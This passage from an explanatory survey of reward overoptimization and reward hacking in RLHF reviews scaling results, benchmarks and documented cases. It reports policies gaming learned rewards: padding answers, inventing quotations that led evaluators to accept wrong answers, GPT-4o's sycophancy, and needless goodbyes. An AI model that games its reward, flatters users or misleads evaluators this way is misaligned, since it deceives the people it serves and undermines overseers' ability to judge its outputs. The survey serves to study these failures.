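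The rule also doesn't transfer directly to PPO. Much of PPO's KL divergence comes from changes that don't raise the reward, so a KL limit of log(pM) could stop training well before quality peaks.

### Collecting new comparisons along the way

Both studies fix the reward model before optimization begins. Developers can instead compare responses from the partly trained policy and use the comparisons to fit a new reward model. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case and found that, if the coefficients stay the same and a total distance d is divided equally among k rounds, the final gold reward increases by β · d · log k. Retraining offsets part of the decline but doesn't change α.

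*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining with a gold model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. The formula predicts slower progress in later rounds but no plateau, so its assumption of constant coefficients probably fails.

### Evidence from human labels

Quality also rises and then falls when people supply the labels and judge the results. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which predates Gao and colleagues' study, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used KL penalties of different strengths to train policies that summarize Reddit posts. People compared the results with summaries written by the original posters. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavy optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's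 preferences.

Stiennon and colleagues also found that PPO and best-of-N gave summaries of similar quality at the same average proxy reward, although PPO had moved further from the starting policy. This agrees with the gold-model results. Their reward models gained about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy with each doubling of the data between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons, so accuracy, rather than the quality of an optimized policy, grew in proportion to log M.

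*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest human counterpart to the gold-model experiment. It trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 10,000 human comparisons and had crowdworkers judge the optimized responses against those of an OpenAI model. As optimization increased, the optimized responses' win rate rose and then fell, for both PPO and best-of-N.

When a single GPT-4 prompt replaced the crowdworkers as annotator and judge, the decline disappeared. Best-of-1,024 also appeared much better than PPO, which strongly contradicted the human results. Dubois and colleagues think noise partly explains the difference. Individual human labels differed from a majority vote 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4, and a simulation that added random errors and a mix of annotators reproduced the decline.

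Label noise can't be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues' labels contained none. But a reward model trained on clean synthetic labels can evidently seem safer to optimize against than one trained on human labels. Aouad and colleagues' most realistic runs are therefore those with noisy labels, 33.6% of which contradicted the gold model. √log M and log M fitted those runs about equally well.

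*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a test that takes fewer resources. The researchers split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized policies against one while scoring them with the other. The two scores agreed early in training and later diverged, and larger reward models were more robust. They did not consider the test conclusive because both reward models might make the same mistakes. When crowdworkers judged policies directly, their preferences did not match the reward model's predictions.

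None of these human studies fitted a formula to the decline or tracked how the peak moved as the number of comparisons grew. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier work on overoptimization used synthetic labels, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to follow a training run. Gold models also leave out the error that arises because people may prefer responses that only appear to be what they want. In an early experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, a robotic hand trained on human comparisons learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

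## Which cases of reward hacking have been documented in RLHF?

Researchers have documented reward hacking in experiments, and companies have described it in chatbots with hundreds of millions of users. Policies have padded their answers, argued persuasively for wrong ones, flattered users and mentioned goblins unusually often. The evidence that a learned reward caused the behavior is strongest where researchers trained several policies that differed only in the reward or in how hard they optimized it. Companies usually haven't published such comparisons for their products.

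### Garbled summaries that scored well

When Stiennon and colleagues optimized heavily against their reward model, people came to dislike the summaries it scored highest. The researchers published eight summaries from a policy with a KL divergence of about 250 nats from its starting point, compared with 18 nats for the policy of the same size in their main results.

One of the Reddit posts was by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics. Its summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". All eight summaries contain a row of question marks and the phrase "negatively effecting", and end with a plea containing "pls". They still convey roughly what each post was about, so the policy apparently fitted some of the content into a high-scoring template.

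Optimization against this reward model almost certainly caused the decline, because the policies in the experiment differed mainly in the strength of the KL penalty.

The reward model may have failed because its training data included no summaries from a policy with a KL divergence anywhere near 250 nats. It was trained on about 47,000 human comparisons, and the most heavily optimized summaries among them came from best-of-63 sampling, at about 3.2 nats. The experiment doesn't show why these particular phrases scored well.

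A failure like this is obvious, and developers can avoid it by stopping earlier. Stiennon and colleagues' better policies showed a milder effect in that their summaries grew longer. Length accounted for about a third of their largest RLHF model's advantage over a model trained only to imitate human summaries. After the researchers corrected for length, people still preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the original posters' about 65% of the time.

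### Longer answers

Wang and colleagues call the exploitation of writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of a policy's reward gain comes from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three kinds of preference data:

- WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to general questions.
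- Stack contains pairs of answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred.
- RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both responses, with prompts designed to make one better than the other.

They sorted responses from before and after training by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average rewards within each bin. A gain within the bins must come from something other than length. The rest of the gain comes from responses getting longer, since longer responses already received higher rewards before training.

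| Data | Average tokens before training | Average tokens after training | Share of reward gain at equal length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among responses of similar length. The 0.02 figure is uncertain because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, but even then only 15% of the gain remained among responses of similar length.

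The win rates measure how often a panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's. For the last column, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with one based only on how close an answer came to a target length. The resulting policy won about as often as the policy trained on human or synthetic preferences.

A preference for long answers among the simulated annotators can't fully explain the results of the policy trained for length. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight samples from the starting policy, it won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer than those from the policy trained for length. Training for length under a KL penalty must have changed the answers in other ways, perhaps by making them more descriptive. Even so, a win rate of 58% is weak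 evidence that a learned reward captured anything beyond length.

The best evidence that the reward model caused the growth in length comes from the Stack dataset. Singhal and colleagues removed preference pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. A policy trained against the new reward model averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training. The simulated annotators preferred its answers to those of the policy trained on the unbalanced data 57% of the time. On the RLCD dataset, balancing the data reduced the average only from 94 to 82 tokens.

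Whether the original Stack run counts as reward hacking depends on whether the extra length helped readers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) lists the run as an example of long responses with reduced quality. But the simulated annotators preferred those responses to the starting policy's, and about half of the reward gain was unrelated to length.

Length bias also affects LLM judges. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on MiniMax's large reasoning model, describes a judge that compared each response with a reference answer and favored longer responses regardless of how good their reasoning was. The developers had varied the lengths in the judge's training data and added adversarial examples, but such precautions often failed once reinforcement learning began. The report gives no figures for the effect. *RLAR* (2026) found that policies trained with GPT-5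 as the judge wrote responses 30% longer than policies trained partly on rule-based rewards.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues studied a failure that people are less likely to notice than a long or garbled answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and to argue for its choice. Then 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read, so the evaluators had to rely partly on the model's argument.

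Wen and colleagues trained one policy against a reward model fitted to preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, and another against a reward model fitted to people's judgments of arguments on the same kind of question. Neither policy became noticeably more accurate, but people accepted both policies' answers more often.

| | Chatbot Arena reward | Task-specific reward |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points |
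| Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | 40.8% | 42.9% |
| Evaluators' error rate after RLHF | 48.2% | 58.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | 46.7% | 41.0% |
| Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | 70.2% | 65.1% |

Guessing between two answers gives an error rate of 50%, so the evaluators were only slightly better than chance at first. The policy trained on the task-specific reward made them worse than chance.

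Both the original and the trained models invented evidence, but the trained models did it more convincingly. Asked about funding for open-access journals, one trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. An evaluator accepted the answer and cited the statistics as the reason. The trained models also argued more consistently, whereas the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

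Several checks support the conclusion that the reward was responsible. Most evaluators (76%) made more errors after the policy was trained with the Chatbot Arena reward, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people. Evaluators spent the full three minutes on each question both before and after training. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the policy for correct answers, accuracy improved and the policy's remaining errors misled people far less often.

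In this case, the reward model may have predicted human approval quite well, because approval did rise. The fault was in what people approved of, so a reward model that matched their judgments more closely could have made the problem worse. The result may not apply to evaluators with more time or better tools. Wen and colleagues report a similar effect in programming, but that experiment rewarded the policy for passing two simple unit tests instead of using a learned reward.

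### Falling coding scores in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains why DeepSeek limited its use of preference rewards. The company trained R1 to reason mainly with automatic checks of mathematics, code and logic. It avoided neural reward models for these tasks because policies had hacked them in large-scale training, and because retraining a reward model takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.

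DeepSeek still used a preference reward model for helpfulness on general requests. It used its own model, DeepSeek-V3, instead of people to label the training pairs, judging each pair four times with the responses in random order. It kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference in score and ensured that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths across the dataset.

Even with these precautions, DeepSeek used the preference reward in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that more steps with it could lead to reward hacking. The paper shows a training run in which the helpfulness reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, falls.

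This result from a large training run is a useful warning, but it doesn't establish that the policy exploited an error in the reward model. The helpfulness model was trained on non-reasoning questions and scored only the final part of each response, so programming ability doesn't measure what it was meant to score. The policy could have become more helpful on general requests while losing some skill at programming. The paper includes no responses from the run that would show how the policy raised its score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where the test matched the reward more closely. In counseling and story writing, scores on benchmarks for those same tasks eventually fell as the reward rose.

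A benchmark score can also drop suddenly because a policy puts its answers in the wrong format. *RLAR* reports that policies trained against three learned reward models scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The prompt told them to write four hash signs before the answer, but they put the answer in a box, as a different benchmark required, which *RLAR* calls format hacking. The policies ignored an instruction and the reward models didn't prevent it, but we can't tell from the zero whether the reward models gave boxed answers higher scores or whether the answers were mathematically wrong.

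### Needless goodbyes in Meta's chatbot

Meta ran one of the few controlled experiments on live users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would respond to a message with a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. They trained it on a million individual messages, labeled by whether each had received a heart, rather than on preference pairs.

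Meta combined the heart reward with a safety reward and a helpfulness reward, which, unlike the heart reward, came from preference pairs. It trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on the heart reward, then randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on the heart reward | Change in Love Reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
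|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The version with the highest weight on the heart reward sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. The version with a weight of 0.1 answered one greeting by saying how nice the chat had been. Both versions trained on the heart reward asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without it.

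Han and colleagues found a likely cause in the training data. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Farewells predicted hearts because of their timing, but the policy could earn the reward by saying goodbye at any point in a conversation.

The versions were otherwise identical, so the heart reward caused the goodbyes. But the goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. Users of the original version gave hearts to about 1 message in 1,000, and the highest weight raised this to 1.28 per 1,000. If an extra 2.1% of replies contained "bye" and each was twice as likely to receive a heart, they would add only about 0.02 hearts per 1,000 messages. Most of the increase probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues also observed.

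The reward model therefore correctly predicted that users would give more hearts, but hearts are a poor measure of how useful a reply is. The helpfulness scores come from another learned reward model, so their fall doesn't directly measure what users lost.

### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon found that the updated model flattered them excessively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

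The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explained more simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

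A new reward signal can weaken the effect of an old one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flattery lowers a response's primary reward by 1 point and raises its thumbs reward by 2 points. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, flattery changes the total by −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, and training discourages it. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the change is −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, and training encourages it, although neither reward has changed.

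OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to release the model. The user trial relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. This made it a poor check on a reward built from thumbs ratings, because anything that wins approval without helping the user would improve both the reward and the trial results.

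The evidence that the thumbs reward caused the sycophancy is much weaker than the evidence about Meta's goodbyes. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says several changes may have contributed, including memory in some cases. It gives no measurements of sycophancy and no results from versions of the update with one change removed. Thumbs ratings are also judgments of single responses, not preference pairs, and OpenAI does not say in the post how it trained the primary reward.

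Preference pairs can produce sycophancy too, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically. Their result resembles the rule that quality improves while it covaries positively with the proxy. Let a be the share of the policy's responses that endorse the user's stated belief, and let b be the strength of optimization. Then

da/db = a(1 − a) · (average reward of responses that agree − average reward of the others)

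Agreement therefore increases at first whenever agreeing responses score higher on average, even if the difference is small. Suppose 30% of responses agree with the user, and the only difference in reward is that these score 0.5 higher than the others. Exponential weighting raises their share to 41% at b = 1 and to 98% at b = 10.

Annotator bias can create this reward gap when developers fit a Bradley–Terry model to the annotators' choices. Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that such gaps were common and that the policy's behavior drifted in every configuration they considered. This makes OpenAI's account more plausible but does not confirm it.

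### Goblins in GPT-5.1 and later models

A year later, OpenAI published a more thorough investigation of a less serious problem. According to *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors increasingly often from GPT-5.1 on. In November 2025, after users complained that the model was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked its responses for verbal habits and included the two creatures at the request of a safety researcher who had noticed them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

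OpenAI was not especially alarmed by this habit until it grew stronger in GPT-5.4. The company then noticed that the habit was concentrated among users who had selected ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference.

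OpenAI looked for a cause in training by comparing responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". A reward intended to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. This is good evidence that the reward favored the habit of mentioning creatures, but those responses may also be more playful in other ways, which could explain their higher scores. Scoring pairs of responses that differ only in the creature words would separate the two explanations.

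OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins and gremlins also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. The company thinks the habit transferred and that later training reinforced it. Developers often reuse a model's responses as examples for further training, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, as well as unusual numbers of references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

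The case shows that rewarding a model for its style can give it an unintended habit. However, OpenAI does not say how it trained the personality reward. It could have used preference pairs, a language model with written criteria or some other method, so the case can't be counted as evidence against preference reward models in particular.

In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favored goblins, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had the Nerdy setting. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless it is "absolutely and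 unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

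## Can a weak reward model be spotted before a policy is trained on it?

Most documented cases of reward hacking were discovered only after a policy had learned to exploit its reward. Training a policy takes a lot of compute, so developers usually test the reward model by itself first. These tests can identify a very poor reward model, but they are much less useful for choosing among decent ones, especially for reinforcement learning.

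### What held-out accuracy misses

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on preference pairs held out of training, which is how often it gives the preferred response the higher score. Labeling errors limit this measured accuracy. If one label in six favors the worse response, as the agreement among InstructGPT's contractors suggested, a reward model that always scored the better response higher would still match only about 83% of the labels.

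Held-out pairs normally come from the same source as the training pairs, so a reward model can be accurate on the held-out pairs and still fail on the responses that optimization favors. Gans gives an example of this with three responses.

High accuracy, like a low average error, can hide rare, large errors. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a phrase that makes a reward model score it above all others, although it is worse than all of them. About 0.2% of pairs include such a response, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. That drop is too small to detect on a test of 2,000 pairs, where a reward model with 90% accuracy has a standard error of 0.7 points. But among 1,000 sampled responses to a prompt, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the phrase, and best-of-N sampling would then return it.

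### Benchmarks with harder comparisons

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced a public benchmark that pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. Reward models had reached 95% accuracy on it by early 2025, according to *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025).

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones, so random scores succeed 25% of the time. The prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Another set has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. On these, a reward model does best if the score gap between right and wrong answers is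 larger than the gaps among the right answers.

Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format, which requires a reward model to rank the correct response above three others. A model that ranks each pair correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, does this only 86% of the time (0.95³).

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models respond to substance or to style. In many earlier tests, a strong language model wrote the better response and a weak one wrote the worse, so a reward model could succeed by recognizing the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote most of both the right and the wrong responses. One correct response explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the response wrong but lowered one reward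 model's score only from 4.48 to 4.47. A longer response with the same error scored 4.66.

Each prompt has a right and a wrong response, both written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. This gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right response has the more elaborate style in the three Easy comparisons, and the wrong one has it in the three Hard comparisons. In the three Normal comparisons, the styles match. A reward model that always chose the more elaborate response would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard.

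The table combines results from Liu and colleagues for the two 2024 models with more recent ones reproduced in *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

| Reward model | Parameters | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama version (2024) | 8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-Reward (2024) | 340B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen version (2025) | 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 74.4% |
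| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen version (2025) | 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 82.6% |

The 2024 Skywork model had the highest average score of the nearly 40 models that Liu and colleagues tested, yet it did worse than chance on Hard comparisons. In mathematics and code, it chose the more elaborate wrong answer about 70% of the time. The 2025 model of the same size improved mainly on Hard comparisons, and the difference between its Easy and Hard scores is about half that of the 2024 model.

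*Skill-RM* (2026) compares leading models as of June 2026. The best scalar reward model it tested is the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2. It scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2 and 92.8% on RM-Bench, and the RM-Bench result implies a Hard score of at least 78%. Skill-RM, an LLM judge built on a 27-billion-parameter model, scored 85.0% and 91.5%. Models can still improve on both benchmarks. On RewardBench 2's precise instructions, Malik and colleagues found that the Skywork model picked the right response only 66% of the time.

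More data probably helped. Skywork's 2024 model started from a Llama model of the same generation and size but learned from a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. It scored 73.1% on RewardBench 2. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of 26 million curated pairs, over 300 times as many. The curation method also changed, so this comparison does not show how much the extra pairs alone contributed.

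Small differences between published scores mean little. Liu and colleagues report a Hard score of 50.7% for the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model, but *Patterning in Practice* reports 62.8% for the same model.

### Rewriting the test

A reward model can also score well on a benchmark by picking up its quirks. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every right answer is in a box and every wrong answer follows the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from over 95% to 73%.

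Ten of the best models on RewardBench were tested with 28 kinds of change to its examples, none of which should have altered which response was better. Some changes were minor, such as typos, paraphrases or extra spaces around punctuation. Others were deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "# bad" to each line of correct code and "# good" to each line of wrong code. Accuracy fell substantially, sometimes below chance. Among the seven scalar reward models, the one with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes. Some of the new errors may not be real ones, because automatic paraphrasing can alter a response's meaning.

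Wu and colleagues also found that RewardBench ranked two reward models in the wrong order. They trained one model in the standard way and the other to give each response and its paraphrase similar scores. The second was 2 to 6 points less accurate on each of RewardBench's four parts, but using it to select responses or examples for further training produced better results, with a win rate of up to 59% against the standard model. A Llama model wrote the paraphrases used in training and also judged these comparisons, which may have favored the second reward model.

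### Searching for the highest-scoring responses

Rewriting a benchmark tests only variations on responses that someone has already chosen. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead tested every possible response of one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol). They had ten open reward models, nine of them in RewardBench's top 20, score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

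Even models from the same developer ranked the tokens very differently, and the reward models tended to overvalue common tokens. One model with 2 billion parameters gave high scores to "love" and "wonder", but gave "blacks" and "pathologist" the same very low score, close to that of "killers". Christian and colleagues found that reward models systematically undervalued references to some identity groups, possibly as a side effect of training them to penalize harmful responses. An average over ordinary test pairs could easily miss such errors.

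An exhaustive search cannot miss a high-scoring token, but it becomes impractical for longer responses. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 66 billion two-token responses. Christian and colleagues therefore used the reward model's gradients to guide their search through longer responses. This method can miss some errors. It also ignores how likely a policy is to give each response, so finding a scoring error doesn't show that training would exploit it.

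### Do benchmark scores predict the policy's quality?

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 predicts results in best-of-16 sampling. They used 113 reward models to select among responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model trained to imitate demonstrations, on seven benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the responses it selected. The researchers used a fairly weak language model because stronger ones gave so many correct responses that the selection mattered less, so the correlation may be lower for a stronger policy.

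They also used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Before PPO, the language model averaged 54.1 across nine benchmarks.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | After best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but weak because of reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
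| Built on Llama Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

(The best-of-16 and PPO scores come from different sets of benchmarks, so they are not directly comparable.)

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and scores after PPO is 0.72, but without the three models that Malik and colleagues deliberately made weak, it is −0.72. Among the nine models in the first row, RewardBench 2 scores vary by almost 19 points, while scores after PPO vary by only 1.2.

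The negative correlation comes largely from the reward models built on Llama Instruct. These had the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and made the best choices in best-of-16 sampling, but they barely improved the policy in PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same line of models as the policy. They advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. The experiment covered only one policy and three reward models from one other line, so it can't show how general this problem is.

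The evidence for RM-Bench is weaker. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models' RM-Bench scores with how well the policies trained on them did on tests of mathematics, code and safety. The correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. They describe this as moderate, and with only four reward models it was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). They also used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code, which could affect the result.

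Benchmark scores can be a poor guide to how well a reward model will work in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores tended to go with worse results after RLHF. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than the RewardBench score. The policy trained with the smallest model tended to raise its reward by writing longer responses, while response lengths stayed much more stable with the largest. *R-Align* (2026) compared two LLM judges with similar benchmark accuracy. The reward rose steadily with both, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

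### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends on the order of its scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied this through reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's responses to a prompt.

To see why it matters, suppose the policy has a separate adjustable weight for each response and turns these weights into probabilities. Without a KL penalty, gradient ascent changes the weight of response y at the rate

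π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

Suppose two responses are equally likely, and a reward model scores the better one 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their weights change at rates of 0.2 and −0.2. If the scores are 0.51 and 0.49 instead, the ranking is still correct, but the rates are 0.005 and −0.005, so the policy initially learns 40 times more slowly.

Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by 10. The result holds for ordinary language models, and for both the true reward and the proxy.

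In a simpler setting with a separate weight for each response, they proved that an almost completely inaccurate reward model can improve a policy faster than a perfectly accurate one. For example, a reward model might give the best of ten responses a score of 1 and the others scores near 0, in the reverse of their true order. It would rank only 9 of the 45 pairs correctly, but it would move the policy quickly towards the best response. A perfectly accurate model that gave all ten almost equal scores would take far longer. For best-of-N sampling, however, perfect accuracy is always optimal, because only the order of the scores matters. This may help explain why RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-N results better than PPO results, though Malik and colleagues did not test whether variance caused the difference.

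Razin and colleagues then trained a Pythia language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by compressing the differences between gold rewards without changing their order. They put all the reward models on a common scale.

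| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For roughly the first two passes through the training prompts, training on a proxy could even raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, but −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures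 come from only six reward models, including one designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so they are better evidence that variance matters than of how much it matters.

High variance does not protect against reward hacking. With longer training, the gold reward of policies trained on the proxies leveled off sooner and could fall. Razin and colleagues also compared four public reward models. The one with the highest variance raised the proxy reward most but not the gold reward, because it was inaccurate. Which reward model was best depended on the policy.

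Developers can measure reward variance without collecting labels, by sampling responses from their policy and scoring them with the reward model. Measuring accuracy on those responses requires new comparisons, but it can reveal problems that a public benchmark misses. In these experiments, reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's responses worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

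### Which ranking errors matter?

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, point out that accuracy counts every ranking error equally, but some errors do little harm and others even help. Suppose the average reward is 0.2, a mediocre response has a probability of 0.3 and a reward of 0.5, and an excellent one a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1. By the formula for the weights, the mediocre response's weight grows at a rate of 0.09 and the excellent one's at 0.008. Training can therefore get stuck on the mediocre response for a long time, and a reward model that wrongly gave it a low score would speed up progress.

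They also show that errors on very improbable responses have little effect over a limited training time. The probability their guarantee allows for such responses shrinks exponentially as that time grows, so a rare error that is harmless in a short run can still ruin a long one. This is compatible with Gans's example, where a rare, overrated response eventually took over.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to develop versions of accuracy that account for how much each ranking error would harm a particular policy. Across several datasets and language model families, these measures usually predicted performance after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

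## How can fewer labels teach a reward model more?

A developer whose reward model does badly on such tests can buy more labels, but each extra label improves the model less than the last. The square-root-logarithm law for this decline assumes the pairs were chosen in advance. Developers can instead choose pairs as the labels come in, or extract more information from each label. Most studies of these methods measure only how well the reward model ranks responses. A few train a policy on the reward model, and hardly any test whether the policy can exploit it.

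### Choosing pairs while the policy trains

The largest reported reduction in labels comes from Google DeepMind. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of running RLHF on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been trained on demonstrations but not yet on preferences. All four use one response pair and one label per prompt.

- Offline RLHF collects every pair from the starting policy, fits a reward model and then trains the policy.
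- Periodic RLHF retrains the reward model and the policy from scratch after every 25,600 labels, then samples the next pairs from the new policy.
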